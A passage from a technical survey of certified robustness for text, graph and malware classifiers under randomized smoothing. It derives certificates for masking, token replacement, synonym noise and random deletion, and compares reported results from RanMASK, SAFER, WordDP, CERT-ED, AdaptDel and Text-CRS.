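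### The cost of a mostly blank text

The accuracy lost to masking depends on the task. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) trained their own RanMASK classifiers at masking rates of 80%, 90% and 95% and reported the best rate for each dataset. On AG News, they obtained 93.91% accuracy and a median radius of two words. At 90% masking, accuracy on spam detection fell only from 98.02% to 97.65%, with a median radius of six words, while accuracy on IMDB film reviews fell from 93.47% to 86.87%, with a median radius of two. The researchers suggest that sentiment is more sensitive to single words such as "not".

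Six words is also the most that 90% masking can certify, so at least half of the spam test set reached the maximum. Certifying a larger radius would require masking more words. When Huang and colleagues used 95% masking on a collection of satirical and genuine news, the median radius rose to seven words, but accuracy fell from 94.22% to 90.10%.

Training on masked inputs is the usual way to limit this loss, and Levine and Feizi did it from the start. They gave blank pixels their own code so that the network could distinguish them from black or grey ones. The separate code mattered little, since filling the blanks with the average grey of the training images reduced the median radius on digits only from eight pixels to seven. A bigger problem was that the networks memorised their training images, even though they were never given a complete one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a network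 given 75 of each image's 1,024 pixels correctly classified 99.33% of masked training images but only 74.08% of masked test images.

Training isn't always possible, because many language models are available only through an interface that returns their output. Without training, p_A is usually low and the radius small. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) proposes masking words as before, prompting the model to fill in the blanks, and then having the same model classify the completed text. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024) describes prompting the model for a fluent sentence with the original meaning.

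Filling in the blanks with a model doesn't affect the proof if the model receives only the masked copy, because the filling and classification steps then count as one base classifier. Wrong predictions from the filling model can only lower p_A.

However, the 2024 work on self-denoised smoothing found that filling in the blanks helps mainly at low masking rates. When most words are missing, the model may produce a sentence with a different meaning, and removing the blanks works much better. This is a serious limitation of filling, since no certificate is possible unless more than half of the words are masked. Removing the blanks also fits the proof, because it too uses only the masked copy. The results in *CERT-ED* also suggest that long runs of blanks are harmful. Huang and colleagues compared RanMASK with a method that deletes words, and deletion was more accurate on all four datasets of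 longer texts. Masking was slightly more accurate on the short items of AG News.

### Resistance to actual attacks

Models trained on masked text also resist many known attacks, but part of this resistance comes from obstructing the attacker's search. Zeng and colleagues show this with a version of RanMASK that masks only 5% of words, far too few for a certificate. Against the synonym-swapping program of Jin and colleagues, this version kept 68.6% accuracy on AG News when it returned the majority vote, but only 13.2% when it averaged the model's numerical scores over the copies instead. They explain that small edits barely move the vote counts, so the attack program has too little information to find the edits that help. At 90% masking, the figures were much closer, at 51.9% and 47.3%.

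*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by varying the number of copies. A model trained on random masks resisted attacks best when each prediction used one masked copy, and became more vulnerable with more copies. Extra copies make the output steadier, and therefore easier to attack, which suggests that much of the apparent robustness came from noise. The paper promotes a competing method, which uses the model's gradients to choose which words to mask.

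*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) compares RanMASK with its own defence and finds that RanMASK loses more accuracy on unaltered text than other defences and needs careful tuning of its masking rate. An attack called MAYA reduced RanMASK's accuracy on AG News to 19.8%. This result is consistent with valid certificates, which cover only a few changed words, because an attack may change many more.

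## What changes when tokens are replaced instead of masked?

A masked copy of the film review shows where words are missing. Uniform replacement fills each gap with a random word from the vocabulary, so a reader can't be sure which words came from the review. This strengthens the certificate by making it harder to tell whether a copy came from the original or from the attacker's version, but the random words can mislead the base classifier.

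### The certificate for uniform replacement

Let V be the vocabulary size. Each token stays the same with probability 1 − b and changes to each of the other V − 1 tokens with probability α = b/(V − 1).

Chen and colleagues derive the certificate by looking only at the d positions the attacker changed, since the others contribute the same factor under both inputs. Let i be the number of these positions at which a copy differs from the original text, and j the number at which it differs from the changed text. Then d − i positions show the original token, d − j show the attacker's token, and the remaining i + j − d show some third token. Over the changed positions, the copy has probability

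α^i (1 − b)^(d−i) from the original, and α^j (1 − b)^(d−j) from the changed text,

so its likelihood ratio is (α/(1 − b))^(j−i).

All copies with the same i and j form a group. The number of ways to fill the changed positions in a group is

C(d, i) × C(i, d − j) × (V − 2)^(i+j−d).

The first factor counts the ways to choose the positions that differ from the original, the second counts the ways to choose which of those show the attacker's token, and the third counts the ways to fill the rest with any of the V − 2 other tokens. Multiplying this count by the probability of a single copy gives the probability of the whole group. As in the general argument, the certifier then sorts the groups by likelihood ratio and adds up their probabilities, starting from the lowest ratio, until they reach p_A. This calculation does not depend on the length of the text.

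With one changed token, a vocabulary of 50,000 and b = 0.9, there are three groups.

| Token shown in the copy | Probability from the original | Probability from the changed text | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original token | 0.1 | 0.000018 | 0.00018 |
| A third token | 0.899982 | 0.899982 | 1 |
| The attacker's token | 0.000018 | 0.1 | about 5,555 |

The worst classifier returns the winning class on every copy that shows the original token. Those copies contribute 0.1 to p_A but only 0.000018 to the vote on the changed text. The rest of p_A comes from copies with a third token, which contribute equally to the vote on both texts. To keep the vote on the changed text above 0.5, p_A must therefore exceed 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.000018, or 0.599982. With masking at the same rate, the threshold is 0.6.

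### Why replacement is never weaker at equal p_A

Chen and colleagues prove that, for the same p_A and the same rate b, uniform replacement certifies at least as large a radius as masking, provided that b is at most 1 − 1/V. They do this by converting a masked copy into one with exactly the distribution of uniform replacement, without using the original text. They fill each blank with a token drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. They then keep each visible token with probability 1 − α/(1 − b), and otherwise replace it with a token drawn the same way.

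Any base classifier for replaced copies can therefore also work on masked copies if it first carries out this conversion. Its votes on the original and changed texts stay the same. The worst case for masking is taken over all such classifiers and others, so it can't be better than the worst case for replacement.

The condition on b ensures that the original token is at least as likely to appear as any other particular token. Without it, the probability of keeping a visible token would be negative. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the limit is 0.99998, which hardly matters in practice. For bits it is 0.5, and the theorem can fail above that. Flipping bits with probability 0.8 is equivalent to flipping them with probability 0.2 and then inverting the whole record, so certifying one changed bit still requires a p_A of 0.875, compared with 0.70 for masking at 0.8.

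The benefit of replacing tokens instead of masking them depends on the vocabulary size. The table gives the p_A needed at b = 0.9, calculated from the formulas above.

| Smoothing distribution | One change | Three changes | Seven changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.60000 | 0.77100 | impossible |
| Replacement, 50,000 tokens | 0.59998 | 0.77095 | 0.99994 |
| Replacement, 256 byte values | 0.59647 | 0.76055 | 0.98740 |

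With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a copy of the original has the attacker's token at a given position only about once in 55,000 draws. So a copy with "found" in that position almost certainly came from the review with "found", just as it would under masking. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any fixed p_A below 1, the two certificates become identical in the limit as the vocabulary grows to infinity.

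When p_A = 1, uniform replacement, like bit flipping, gives an unlimited radius, while masking at a rate of 0.9 certifies at most six tokens. But with a large vocabulary this advantage is very hard to achieve, because certifying a seventh token already requires the base classifier to be wrong on fewer than one copy in 10,000. For bytes, the limit is about one copy in 80.

### Why p_A may not be equal

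The theorem compares the two rules at the same p_A, but a real base classifier may do worse on one kind of copy than on the other. A blank marks where a word is missing, whereas a random word adds false information that the classifier has to recognise and ignore.

Chen and colleagues' experiments with safety detectors, which judge whether a prompt is harmful, show that the difference can matter. Their system tries to reconstruct the text of each copy before the detector reads it, and reconstruction from blanks is a different task from reconstruction from wrong words. At a rate of 0.1, a detector built on the language model Llama-3-8B had an average certified radius of 1.82 tokens with masking and 1.54 with uniform replacement. For GPT-4o the figures were 2.00 and 2.02. Since replacement can't have the smaller radius at equal p_A, the Llama detector must have had a lower p_A under replacement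 on at least some prompts. (Such a low rate can yield a certificate here because the detectors flag a prompt once its average score exceeds 0.000046, instead of one half.)

For text, the choice between replacing and masking tokens depends almost entirely on which kind of noisy copy the base classifier handles better. But for data with few possible values, the form of the noise itself makes a large difference.

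### Flipped bits

A bit has only two possible values, so every copy has either the original bit or the attacker's bit at each changed position. With two changed bits and a flip probability of 0.2, the copies fall into three groups, depending on whether they have the attacker's bit at neither, one or both of the changed positions.

| Changed positions in the copy | Probability from the original | Probability from the changed input | Likelihood ratio |
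|---|---|---|---|
| Both show the original bit | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1/16 |
| One shows each | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Both show the attacker's bit | 0.04 | 0.64 | 16 |

Suppose p_A = 0.95. The worst classifier returns the winning class on the whole first group and on 0.31 of the second, so the winning class keeps only 0.04 + 0.31 = 0.35 of the vote on the changed input. With p_A = 0.98, the first two groups account for 0.96, and the remaining 0.02 has to come from the third, whose copies are sixteen times as likely under the changed input as under the original. The guaranteed vote is then 0.04 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.68, which is enough for a certificate. An increase of three percentage points in p_A therefore nearly doubles the guarantee.

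### Sparse data and graphs

A single flip probability works badly when nearly all bits are 0, as in most graphs. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* gives the example of Cora-ML, a network of research papers linked by citations. In a version with 2,810 nodes, flipping each bit with probability 0.01 would add about 79,000 false edges, or 28 per node, while the average node has six real ones. A much lower probability would preserve the graph but give hardly any guarantee.

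The paper's solution is a smoothing distribution that deletes each existing edge with probability p₋ and adds each missing edge with a separate probability p₊, so p₋ can be large while p₊ stays small. The certificate also has two radii, r_d for edges an attacker deletes and r_a for edges the attacker adds. To cover any r changes, the certifier checks every way of splitting r into deletions and additions.

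The copies still fall into a few groups, even though the noise now depends on the value of each bit. Let q be the number of changed bits at which a copy differs from the original. The likelihood ratio is

((1 − p₋)/p₊)^(q − r_d) × ((1 − p₊)/p₋)^(q − r_a).

The likelihood ratio depends only on how many of the changed bits differ, not on which ones, so there are only r_a + r_d + 1 groups. The grouping that Lee and colleagues used could produce up to 6 × 10¹³ for a graph with 2,810 nodes. The probability of group q is the chance of getting q heads in total from r_a coins that land heads with probability p₊ and r_d coins that land heads with probability p₋. If p₊ + p₋ is below 1, the ratio rises with q, so the algorithm can process the groups in order without sorting them.

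The next table shows the p_A needed to certify one or two changed edges, calculated from this formula for p₊ = 0.01 and p₋ = 0.6, and for a single flip probability of 0.1.

| Attacker's change | p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.6 | Both 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One edge deleted | 0.697 | 0.944 |
| Two edges deleted | 0.816 | 0.994 |
| One edge added | 0.825 | 0.944 |
| Two edges added | 0.986 | 0.994 |

Deletions are easier to certify than additions because any given edge is already missing from 60% of the copies of the original graph. An edge that the attacker adds appears in 40% of the copies of the changed graph but only 1% of the copies of the original.

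The paper's experiments on a standard graph neural network, in which the attacker changed the nodes' attributes, follow the same pattern. These attributes are also sparse lists of bits. A single flip probability of 0.1, the highest that left reasonable accuracy, gave an average certified radius of 2.03 bits. Levine and Feizi's random masking gave 2.01 with a fifth of the entries visible. With p₊ = 0.01 and p₋ = 0.6, the average rose to 9.99 deleted bits or 3.38 added ones. Raising p₋ to 0.8 increased these averages to 12.65 and 4.94.

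Edges were harder to certify than attributes, and added edges were the hardest. Since most nodes have few neighbours, an attacker can often change a node's predicted class by linking it to a few nodes of another class. The paper concludes that none of the three kinds of network tested is really robust, especially to changes in the graph's structure.

Setting p₊ to zero, so that the noise only deletes edges, considerably raised the share of nodes certified against deletions. If an attacker has already added false edges to the graph, deleting them restores the clean graph. A certificate against that many deletions therefore proves that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer as it would on the clean graph.

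### Noise drawn from synonyms

Replacing most words of a review with random ones usually destroys its meaning. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) instead draws the replacements from words of similar meaning. In one copy of its example sentence, "an old story for young girls" becomes "an aged tale for boyish ladies".

Each word has a synonym list, which contains the words that the attacker may substitute, and a noise set, from which the smoothing distribution draws a replacement. Every member of the noise set, including the word itself, is equally likely to be drawn. Suppose "found" and "discovered" each have a noise set of 100 words, and the two sets share 98 of them. If the attacker swaps one word for the other, 2% of the copies of the original review can't come from the changed review. All other copies are equally likely under both. As with masking, the only likelihood ratios among copies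 of the original are 0 and 1, and the winning class's share of the vote falls by at most 0.02.

For several changed words the overlaps multiply. With R changed words, the vote for any class can shift by at most

q = 1 − (product of the R smallest overlaps),

where the overlap of a word is the share of its noise set that it has in common with the noise set of its least favourable synonym. The certificate holds if p_A − p_B > 2q, with p_B the vote share of the strongest rival. Ten changed words with an overlap of 0.98 each give q = 0.183, so with two classes p_A must exceed 0.683. With 35 such words, the shared part falls below one half, and even a unanimous vote isn't enough.

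Ye and colleagues let the attacker change every word of a review, which may have hundreds. They can do so because many swaps don't weaken the guarantee. To build the noise sets, they first group all words connected by chains of synonyms. If a group has fewer than 100 words, the whole group becomes the noise set of each member. The overlap is then 1, and swapping one member for another doesn't change the distribution of copies. In larger groups, each word's noise set consists of the 100 words in the group closest to it in meaning, so a swap may weaken the guarantee. The 100-word limit avoids the problem that Jia and colleagues met when they tried to merge all interchangeable words.

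The size limit of 100 is a compromise. Using a small convolutional network on IMDB film reviews, Ye and colleagues got 88.47% accuracy but only 65.58% certified accuracy with a limit of 20, compared with 88.09% and 81.16% with a limit of 100. At 1,000, the copies differed so much from the original that accuracy fell to 67.54%, although nearly all correctly classified reviews were also certified.

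With BERT, Ye and colleagues' method reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on a sample of 1,250 IMDB reviews, compared with 79.74% for Jia and colleagues' interval bounds on a convolutional network. Ordinary BERT classified 91% of reviews correctly, but only 20.1% when attacked with Jin and colleagues' program. On Amazon product reviews with five possible labels, Ye and colleagues' method reached a certified accuracy of only 24.92% with the convolutional network, compared with 14.00% for interval bounds.

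The 87.35% figure covers an attacker who may replace any number of words, but only with words from the defender's synonym lists. A word's list contains those whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as its own, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The figure doesn't cover even one replacement from outside the list, or any inserted or deleted word.

### WordDP

*Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) applies to text the privacy argument that Lecuyer and colleagues used for images. Its method, WordDP, treats a text as a database and each word as a record. The attacker may replace up to L words with listed synonyms.

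In principle, WordDP picks rewrites of the text with up to L synonym swaps, favouring those whose scores are close to the input's, and averages the model's scores over them. A parameter ε sets the strength of this preference. The certificate requires the winning class's average score to be more than e^(2ε) times that of any other class. With two classes, that score must be above 0.731 for ε = 0.5 and above 0.953 for ε = 1.5. In experiments on film reviews, almost no text could be certified once ε reached about 1.5.

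Wang and colleagues draw rewrites uniformly and weight each score according to the probability its rewrite should have had, because sampling with those probabilities directly would require running the model on every permitted rewrite. They report that certifying a film review takes 6.25 seconds on average, compared with 230.35 seconds for SAFER, which must compute the overlaps between noise sets.

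The proof has a gap, however. It assumes that the original and changed texts have the same set of possible rewrites, but each set contains only rewrites within L swaps of its own text. If L is 40, a rewrite that is 40 swaps from the attacker's version may be 80 swaps from the original. The original can't produce that rewrite, but the form of differential privacy that Wang and colleagues use doesn't allow an outcome to be possible for one text and impossible for the other. The two sets are guaranteed to match only if L is at least the number of words that have synonyms, which is unlikely for a long film review when L is 20 or 40.

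Wang and colleagues also attacked texts with a synonym-swapping program and measured how often WordDP was right on altered versions of texts it had certified. Its accuracy on unaltered texts was close to 100%, so if the certificates hold, accuracy on the altered versions should be about as high. It reached 97.2% on film reviews, but no more than 71.9% on AG News. The gap in the proof could explain the lower AG News figure. So could the attack program, which takes its replacements from WordNet, a lexical database, and may have used words missing from the defender's lists. Wang and colleagues compare the 97.2% with 72.7% for SAFER, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. They describe the baseline figures as ordinary accuracy on attacked texts, while the WordDP figure counts only texts whose originals WordDP had certified.

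### The dispute over synonym lists

Certificates can cover many more word changes when replacements must come from a synonym list than when they can be any word. On IMDB reviews, Huang and colleagues used masking to certify a median radius of two words against arbitrary replacements, while SAFER certified most reviews even when every word could be swapped for a synonym.

But the larger guarantee holds only if the attacker uses substitutions from the list. Zeng and colleagues object to this assumption, and RanMASK does not make it. If the attacker substitutes even one word from outside the list, the certificate no longer covers the text, no matter how many listed swaps the text would have withstood.

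Ye and colleagues leave such attacks to future work. They suggest a simple remedy, which is to add a symbol for unknown words to every synonym set, and expect that better remedies exist. If the symbol were only as likely to be drawn as each other member of the noise sets, the sets of two unrelated words would overlap by only about 1%. Certifying even one change takes an overlap of more than one half, so the symbol would have to appear in more than half of all draws. The noise would then be mostly masking, and the radius would shrink accordingly.

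The lists are also useful because they are meant to exclude replacements that change what a text means. If an attacker turns "good" into "bad" in a short review, the correct label may change too, and a certificate that covers this swap would then guarantee the wrong answer. Lists are therefore a good model of attackers whose text must keep its meaning for human readers. They are a worse model of spammers, whose messages can contain odd words and still work.

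Even for the first kind of attacker, certified accuracies are comparable only when the lists are the same, because a shorter list permits fewer swaps and makes certification easier. Jia and colleagues certified 74.2% of film reviews with their interval bounds. Ye and colleagues built their lists differently and certified 79.74% with the same method, although other details of the two experiments may also have contributed to the difference.

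## How can inserted and deleted tokens be certified?

An attacker who inserts one word at the start of a review shifts every other word, so a certificate in Hamming distance no longer applies.

Masking can't certify inserted or deleted words, because a masked copy shows the position of each visible word. If a copy shows only the third and seventeenth words of a review, inserting one word before them makes them the fourth and eighteenth, so masking produces a different copy. The original and longer reviews therefore have almost no copies in common. Deleting the hidden words instead of masking them solves this problem, because both reviews can then shrink to the same two words, and the copy doesn't show how many words were deleted.

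Huang and colleagues' method, RS-Del (randomised deletion), makes each noisy copy of a sequence by deleting each element independently with probability b and joining up what remains. Although the noise consists only of deletions, the certificate also covers insertions and substitutions. Smoothing noise can differ from the attack as long as similar inputs produce mostly the same copies.

### The bound from the longest common subsequence

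A subsequence of a text is what remains after deleting some of its words and keeping the rest in order. The longest common subsequence of two texts is the longest one they share. For "the plot is thin" and "frankly the story is thin", it is "the is thin".

Let the original text x have n words, the changed text x′ have n′ words, and their longest common subsequence have m words. With probability b^(n−m), the noise deletes all n − m words of x outside this subsequence, leaving a copy made only of shared words. In the worst case, the classifier assigns every other copy of x to the winning class. The copies made only of shared words therefore contribute at least p_A − (1 − b^(n−m)) to that class's vote share.

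Now take any particular choice of k shared words to keep. The noise makes this choice with probability (1 − b)^k b^(n−k) when it starts from x, and (1 − b)^k b^(n′−k) when it starts from x′. The second probability is b^(n′−n) times the first, whatever the value of k. The votes from shared words therefore carry over to x′ multiplied by this factor. Ignoring all other votes on x′ gives

vote on x′ ≥ b^(n′−n) × (p_A − 1 + b^(n−m)).

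With b = 0.9 and p_A = 0.95, the bound for the two example sentences is 0.9 × (0.95 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.765, so the answer can't change. The argument works for any common subsequence, but the longest gives the best bound.

This bound can be lower than the one the Neyman–Pearson calculation would give. That calculation ranks copies by likelihood ratio, which depends on how many ways deletion can produce each copy. For example, "The plot is thin and the end is near" can be reduced to "the" in two ways. The calculation would require counting these ways for every copy and every changed text within the radius, which Huang and colleagues regard as intractable. If no word occurs twice and the attacker adds only new words, each copy arises in one way and the two bounds are equal. Bytes repeat constantly in files, so the simpler bound may be unnecessarily low for them.

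### Why substitution is the worst case

Suppose the attacker makes r edits, of which i are insertions, d are deletions and the rest are substitutions. Each deletion or substitution removes one word of the original, and the length changes by i − d. The bound then becomes

vote on x′ ≥ (b^r − b^i (1 − p_A)) / b^d.

If all r edits are substitutions, the guarantee equals b^r − (1 − p_A). Replacing a substitution with an insertion makes b^i smaller, so less is subtracted. Replacing it with a deletion divides the result by b, which raises it whenever it is positive. Substitutions therefore give the lowest guarantee, because a substitution both removes a word that may have increased the vote and adds one that may reduce it, while an insertion or a deletion does only one. A certificate for r substitutions therefore covers every mix of r edits.

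The next table applies the bound to b = 0.9 and p_A = 0.95.

| Edits the attacker may make | Guaranteed vote after r edits | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Any mix, or substitutions only | 0.9^r − 0.05 | 5 |
| Insertions only | 0.95 × 0.9^r | 6 |
| Deletions only | 1 − 0.05 / 0.9^r | 21 |

After five edits of any kind, the winning class still has at least 0.590 − 0.05 = 0.540 of the vote. With six, the guaranteed share drops to 0.481, which is too low to certify the prediction.

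An attacker who can only delete words is much weaker, because every copy of the shortened text could also have come from the original. Any of those copies that the classifier assigns to another class are therefore already counted in the 5% of votes that the winning class lost on the original. Deleting 21 words can multiply that 5% by at most 9.1, to about 46%.

If the attacker can insert and delete words but not substitute them, the radius is six. But replacing a word then takes two edits, so this certificate covers only three replaced words, compared with five when a substitution counts as one edit.

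Certifying against r arbitrary edits requires p_A to exceed 1.5 − b^r. Independent masking has the same threshold for r changed words, so at equal p_A, covering insertions and deletions as well does not reduce the certified radius. For b = 0.9, the radius is at most six in both cases.

### Edited bytes in malware

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on classifying Windows programs as malicious or benign. Their main dataset, Sleipnir2, has about 69,500 files, of which half are malicious and 13,904 are for testing. They used MalConv, a convolutional network that reads up to 2 MB of raw bytes, as the base classifier and trained it on files with most bytes deleted. For each test file, they drew 1,000 copies to choose the class and 4,000 more to certify it.

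| Deletion probability | Accuracy | Median radius in bytes | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 98.9% | – | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

With a 99.5% deletion rate, certified accuracy at a radius of 128 bytes was 91%. The median certified radius is close to the maximum possible at every deletion rate, so the votes must have been nearly unanimous on at least half of the files. Only a higher deletion rate can raise that maximum much, and a rate of 99.9% lowers accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

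Surprisingly, a detector still works on such fragments. At 99.5% deletion, a copy of a 250 KB file keeps only about 1,250 bytes, although 1,000 copies together include more than 99% of the file. Huang and colleagues suggest that signs of malware may occur in several places, or survive in features such as file size and the frequency of each byte value. They also suspect that the datasets may be easy for this method. Accuracy fell more on their second dataset, VTFeed, which has about 278,000 files submitted to the scanning service VirusTotal over two weeks. Deleting 99% of bytes there cut accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

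A radius of 128 bytes is small for a program but not trivial. Huang and colleagues ran a commercial set of detection rules on a sample of VTFeed files and found that 83% of the matches each depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so editing those bytes could evade most of the rules. Two published attacks on learned detectors alter file headers, with a median edit distance below 128 bytes. Other attacks change tens of kilobytes or several megabytes, far beyond any radius in the table.

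Smoothing can delete whole machine instructions, which a disassembler can identify, and count edits in instructions rather than bytes. Since one instruction can occupy several bytes, the certificate may then cover a larger change to the file. With 99.5% deletion, accuracy was 96.8% and the median radius was 137 instructions or other units.

Another way is to favour the class that attackers want to escape. Malware authors want malicious files to look benign and gain little from the reverse. Huang and colleagues therefore let the smoothed classifier label a file malicious when as few as 5% of its copies get that label, and made the base classifier stricter about assigning it to keep the false alarm rate at 0.5%. The median certified radius rose from 137 to 578 bytes for malicious files and fell to 10 for benign ones. The smoothed classifier missed 6.6% of malicious files, compared with 6.8%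 before the change.

At equal rates of deletion and masking, RS-Del also had higher certified accuracy at every radius than a version of MalConv smoothed by masking, whose certificate covers only substitutions. Since the thresholds are nearly the same, the advantage must come mainly from the base classifier. Huang and colleagues found that training converged more slowly on masked files, which may explain the advantage.

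### Texts with more than two classes

In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues extended the method to text classification with any number of classes. Their proof adds an upper limit on how far a rival can rise. After r substitutions, a rival with vote share p_B can have at most p_B + 1 − b^r. The winning class is safe if

p_A − p_B > 2(1 − b^r),

and substitution is again the worst case. Suppose b = 0.9, p_A = 0.70 and no rival has more than 10% of the votes. This condition certifies three edits, whereas requiring the winning class to keep a majority would certify only two.

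The next table compares CERT-ED with the RanMASK classifiers that Huang and colleagues trained, both based on RoBERTa. It gives the rate they highlighted for each dataset, with the masking result before the deletion result.

| Dataset | Rate | Accuracy | Median radius | Median number of texts covered (log₁₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 80% | 93.91% / 93.33% | 2 / 2 | 12.25 / 12.65 |
| IMDB reviews | 90% | 86.87% / 88.26% | 2 / 2 | 14.02 / 14.49 |
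| Spam detection | 90% | 97.65% / 97.81% | 6 / 6 | 37.49 / 38.66 |
| Unreliable news | 90% | 97.91% / 98.28% | 6 / 6 | 34.51 / 37.94 |
| Satirical news | 95% | 90.10% / 92.07% | 7 / 8 | 47.09 / 54.76 |

On the four datasets with longer texts, deletion was more accurate than masking and its certificates covered more texts. Results were mixed on AG News, where items average only 38 words. At a rate of 90%, masking had higher accuracy than deletion (92.43% against 91.72%) and a larger median radius (four words against three edits). Huang and colleagues suggest that blanks help in short texts because they preserve the number and positions of words. On the longer IMDB reviews, at a rate of 95%, the masking classifier's accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, while the deletion classifier's was 85.58%.

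Deletion is also cheaper, because the model reads much shorter inputs. Certification was about three times as fast as with RanMASK.

### Counting the texts a certificate covers

Comparing the two methods by radius alone understates what deletion certifies, because a radius of two covers different sets of texts in each case. With a 50-word text and a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens, the size used in *CERT-ED*, substituting one word can produce 2,513,200 other texts. A certificate for one edit covers all of these, another 2,563,465 texts with one inserted word, and up to 50 with one deleted. That is about twice as many texts as a certificate for one substitution covers, and the gap widens as the radius grows.

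Huang and colleagues therefore report the number of texts within the certified radius, which they call certified cardinality. They calculate it exactly for Hamming distance. For edit distance, an exact count takes a lot of computation because different sequences of edits can lead to the same text, so they use a lower bound that is typically about ten times too small.

Each additional edit that a certificate allows greatly multiplies the number of texts it covers. In a text of 385 words, the average length in the satirical news dataset, one word can be substituted in about 19 million ways. Huang and colleagues report that on this dataset CERT-ED covers up to 10¹⁰ times as many texts as RanMASK at the same accuracy, but one or two extra edits could produce that gain. The count also weights every covered text equally. Nearly all of these texts are strings of random words that no attacker would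 send, so a larger count may not mean much better protection against plausible attacks.

### Resistance to attack programs

Certified cardinality doesn't predict which method better resists a particular attack. Huang and colleagues ran five attack programs against both classifiers at a rate of 90%. CERT-ED kept higher accuracy on every dataset against the three programs that substitute words or alter characters. On AG News, its accuracy was 56.1% against Jin and colleagues' program, compared with 48.5% for RanMASK.

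The other two programs can insert words, which is the kind of attack deletion was meant to cover, yet CERT-ED did worse than RanMASK against them on AG News and IMDB. Against one of them, Clare, CERT-ED's accuracy on AG News was 67.9%, compared with 77.3% for RanMASK. Part of the difference probably comes from the test, which gave each attack ten minutes and counted a timeout as a failed attack. Because CERT-ED answers faster, Clare made an average of 8,891 queries against it and 4,253 against RanMASK, which made the attack on CERT-ED stronger.

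### Deletion rates that depend on length

A deletion rate of 90% leaves about four words of an average AG News item but 38 of an average item of satirical news. One rate for all texts may therefore delete too much from short ones and too little from long ones. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues instead set the rate for a text of n words to

the larger of b_min and 1 − k/n,

where b_min is a minimum rate and k is a constant. For texts long enough to exceed the minimum, this leaves about k words on average. Suppose b_min = 0.9 and texts in the dataset average 230 words, so that k = 23. A text of 460 words then has a rate of 95%. With a fixed rate, moving from 90% to 95% would raise the ceiling on the radius from six edits to 13. The minimum prevents the rate for short texts from falling so low that no certificate is possible.

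The proof needs an extra step because an insertion or deletion now also changes the deletion rate. With a fixed rate, every copy made of shared words became more or less likely by the same factor, b^(n′−n), but with a variable rate the factor depends on the number of words in the copy. If an attacker adds one word to the 460-word text, the rate rises from 95% to about 95.01%. A particular choice of ten shared words is then 0.98 times as likely as before, and a particular choice of 40 is 0.91 times as likely. The worst classifier would therefore concentrate its correct votes on long copies, which lose the most probability.

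Huang and colleagues find this worst case by solving another knapsack problem. Each group consists of copies of the same length, and the capacity is the part of p_A that must come from shared words. A similar calculation gives an upper bound on the probability of the strongest rival class.

They also can't rely on the earlier proof that substitution is the worst edit. Their algorithm therefore checks every mix of insertions, deletions and substitutions that totals r edits, and increases r until a mix fails the check. For ten edits there are 66 mixes. One check covers all texts with the same mix, since the bounds depend only on the lengths of the two texts and of their longest common subsequence.

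A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and uses the training data to search for the best number of words to keep in each group. Huang and colleagues tested both versions with RoBERTa on spam, unreliable news, IMDB reviews and Yelp reviews with five possible labels. Compared with CERT-ED and RanMASK, the mean certified radius rose by more than 50% on average, and accuracy on unaltered text fell by at most two percentage points. The gains were largest for long texts.

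They also report an improvement of "up to 30 orders of magnitude" in the median number of texts covered by a certificate. In *CERT-ED*'s results for spam, the median count was 10^38.66 at a median radius of six edits and 10^67.04 at a median radius of ten, so four more edits added 28 orders of magnitude. On texts of similar length, 30 orders would correspond to a gain in radius of only about four or five edits.

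### Certificates in embedding space

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) instead keeps the text at a fixed length, by padding short texts with blank tokens and cutting long ones. It represents each token by its embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning. It describes every attack as a permutation, which moves tokens to new positions, combined with a change to some of the embeddings. Reordering words is purely a permutation, and swapping synonyms changes only embeddings. An insertion can combine the two, by moving later words along and turning a padding token into the new word.

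Zhang and colleagues use a different kind of noise for each kind of attack. For synonym substitution, they sample replacements from a distribution that favours words close in meaning. They shuffle positions uniformly at random for reordering, add Gaussian noise to the embeddings for insertion, and set randomly chosen embeddings to zero for deletion. On AG News, Amazon and IMDB texts, they report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% against five representative attacks.

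A certificate against insertion or deletion in this framework has two radii, one for how far words may move and one for how much the embeddings may change. Zhang and colleagues call their radii "practical" because they correspond to a number of altered words. But a certificate for an edit distance of one must cover every one-word edit, including the insertion of any word at the start, which moves all the others. According to *CERT-ED*, the *Text-CRS* certificates have an edit-distance radius of zero for any text longer than two words.

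These claims are compatible, because a *Text-CRS* certificate can cover some insertions and deletions without covering all of them. For instance, it may protect a review against a word added near the end if the word's embedding is close to the padding token's, but not against the same word added at the beginning. Its advantage is that it can certify reordering directly. In edit distance, moving one word takes two edits, a deletion and an insertion, so shuffling a whole sentence can easily exceed the certified radius.

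## What does estimating by sampling do to the guarantee?

The certificates described so far depend on p_A, which the certifier usually has to estimate from a sample of perturbed copies. The guarantee then holds with high probability instead of with certainty, and the certified radius may be smaller than the true p_A would allow.

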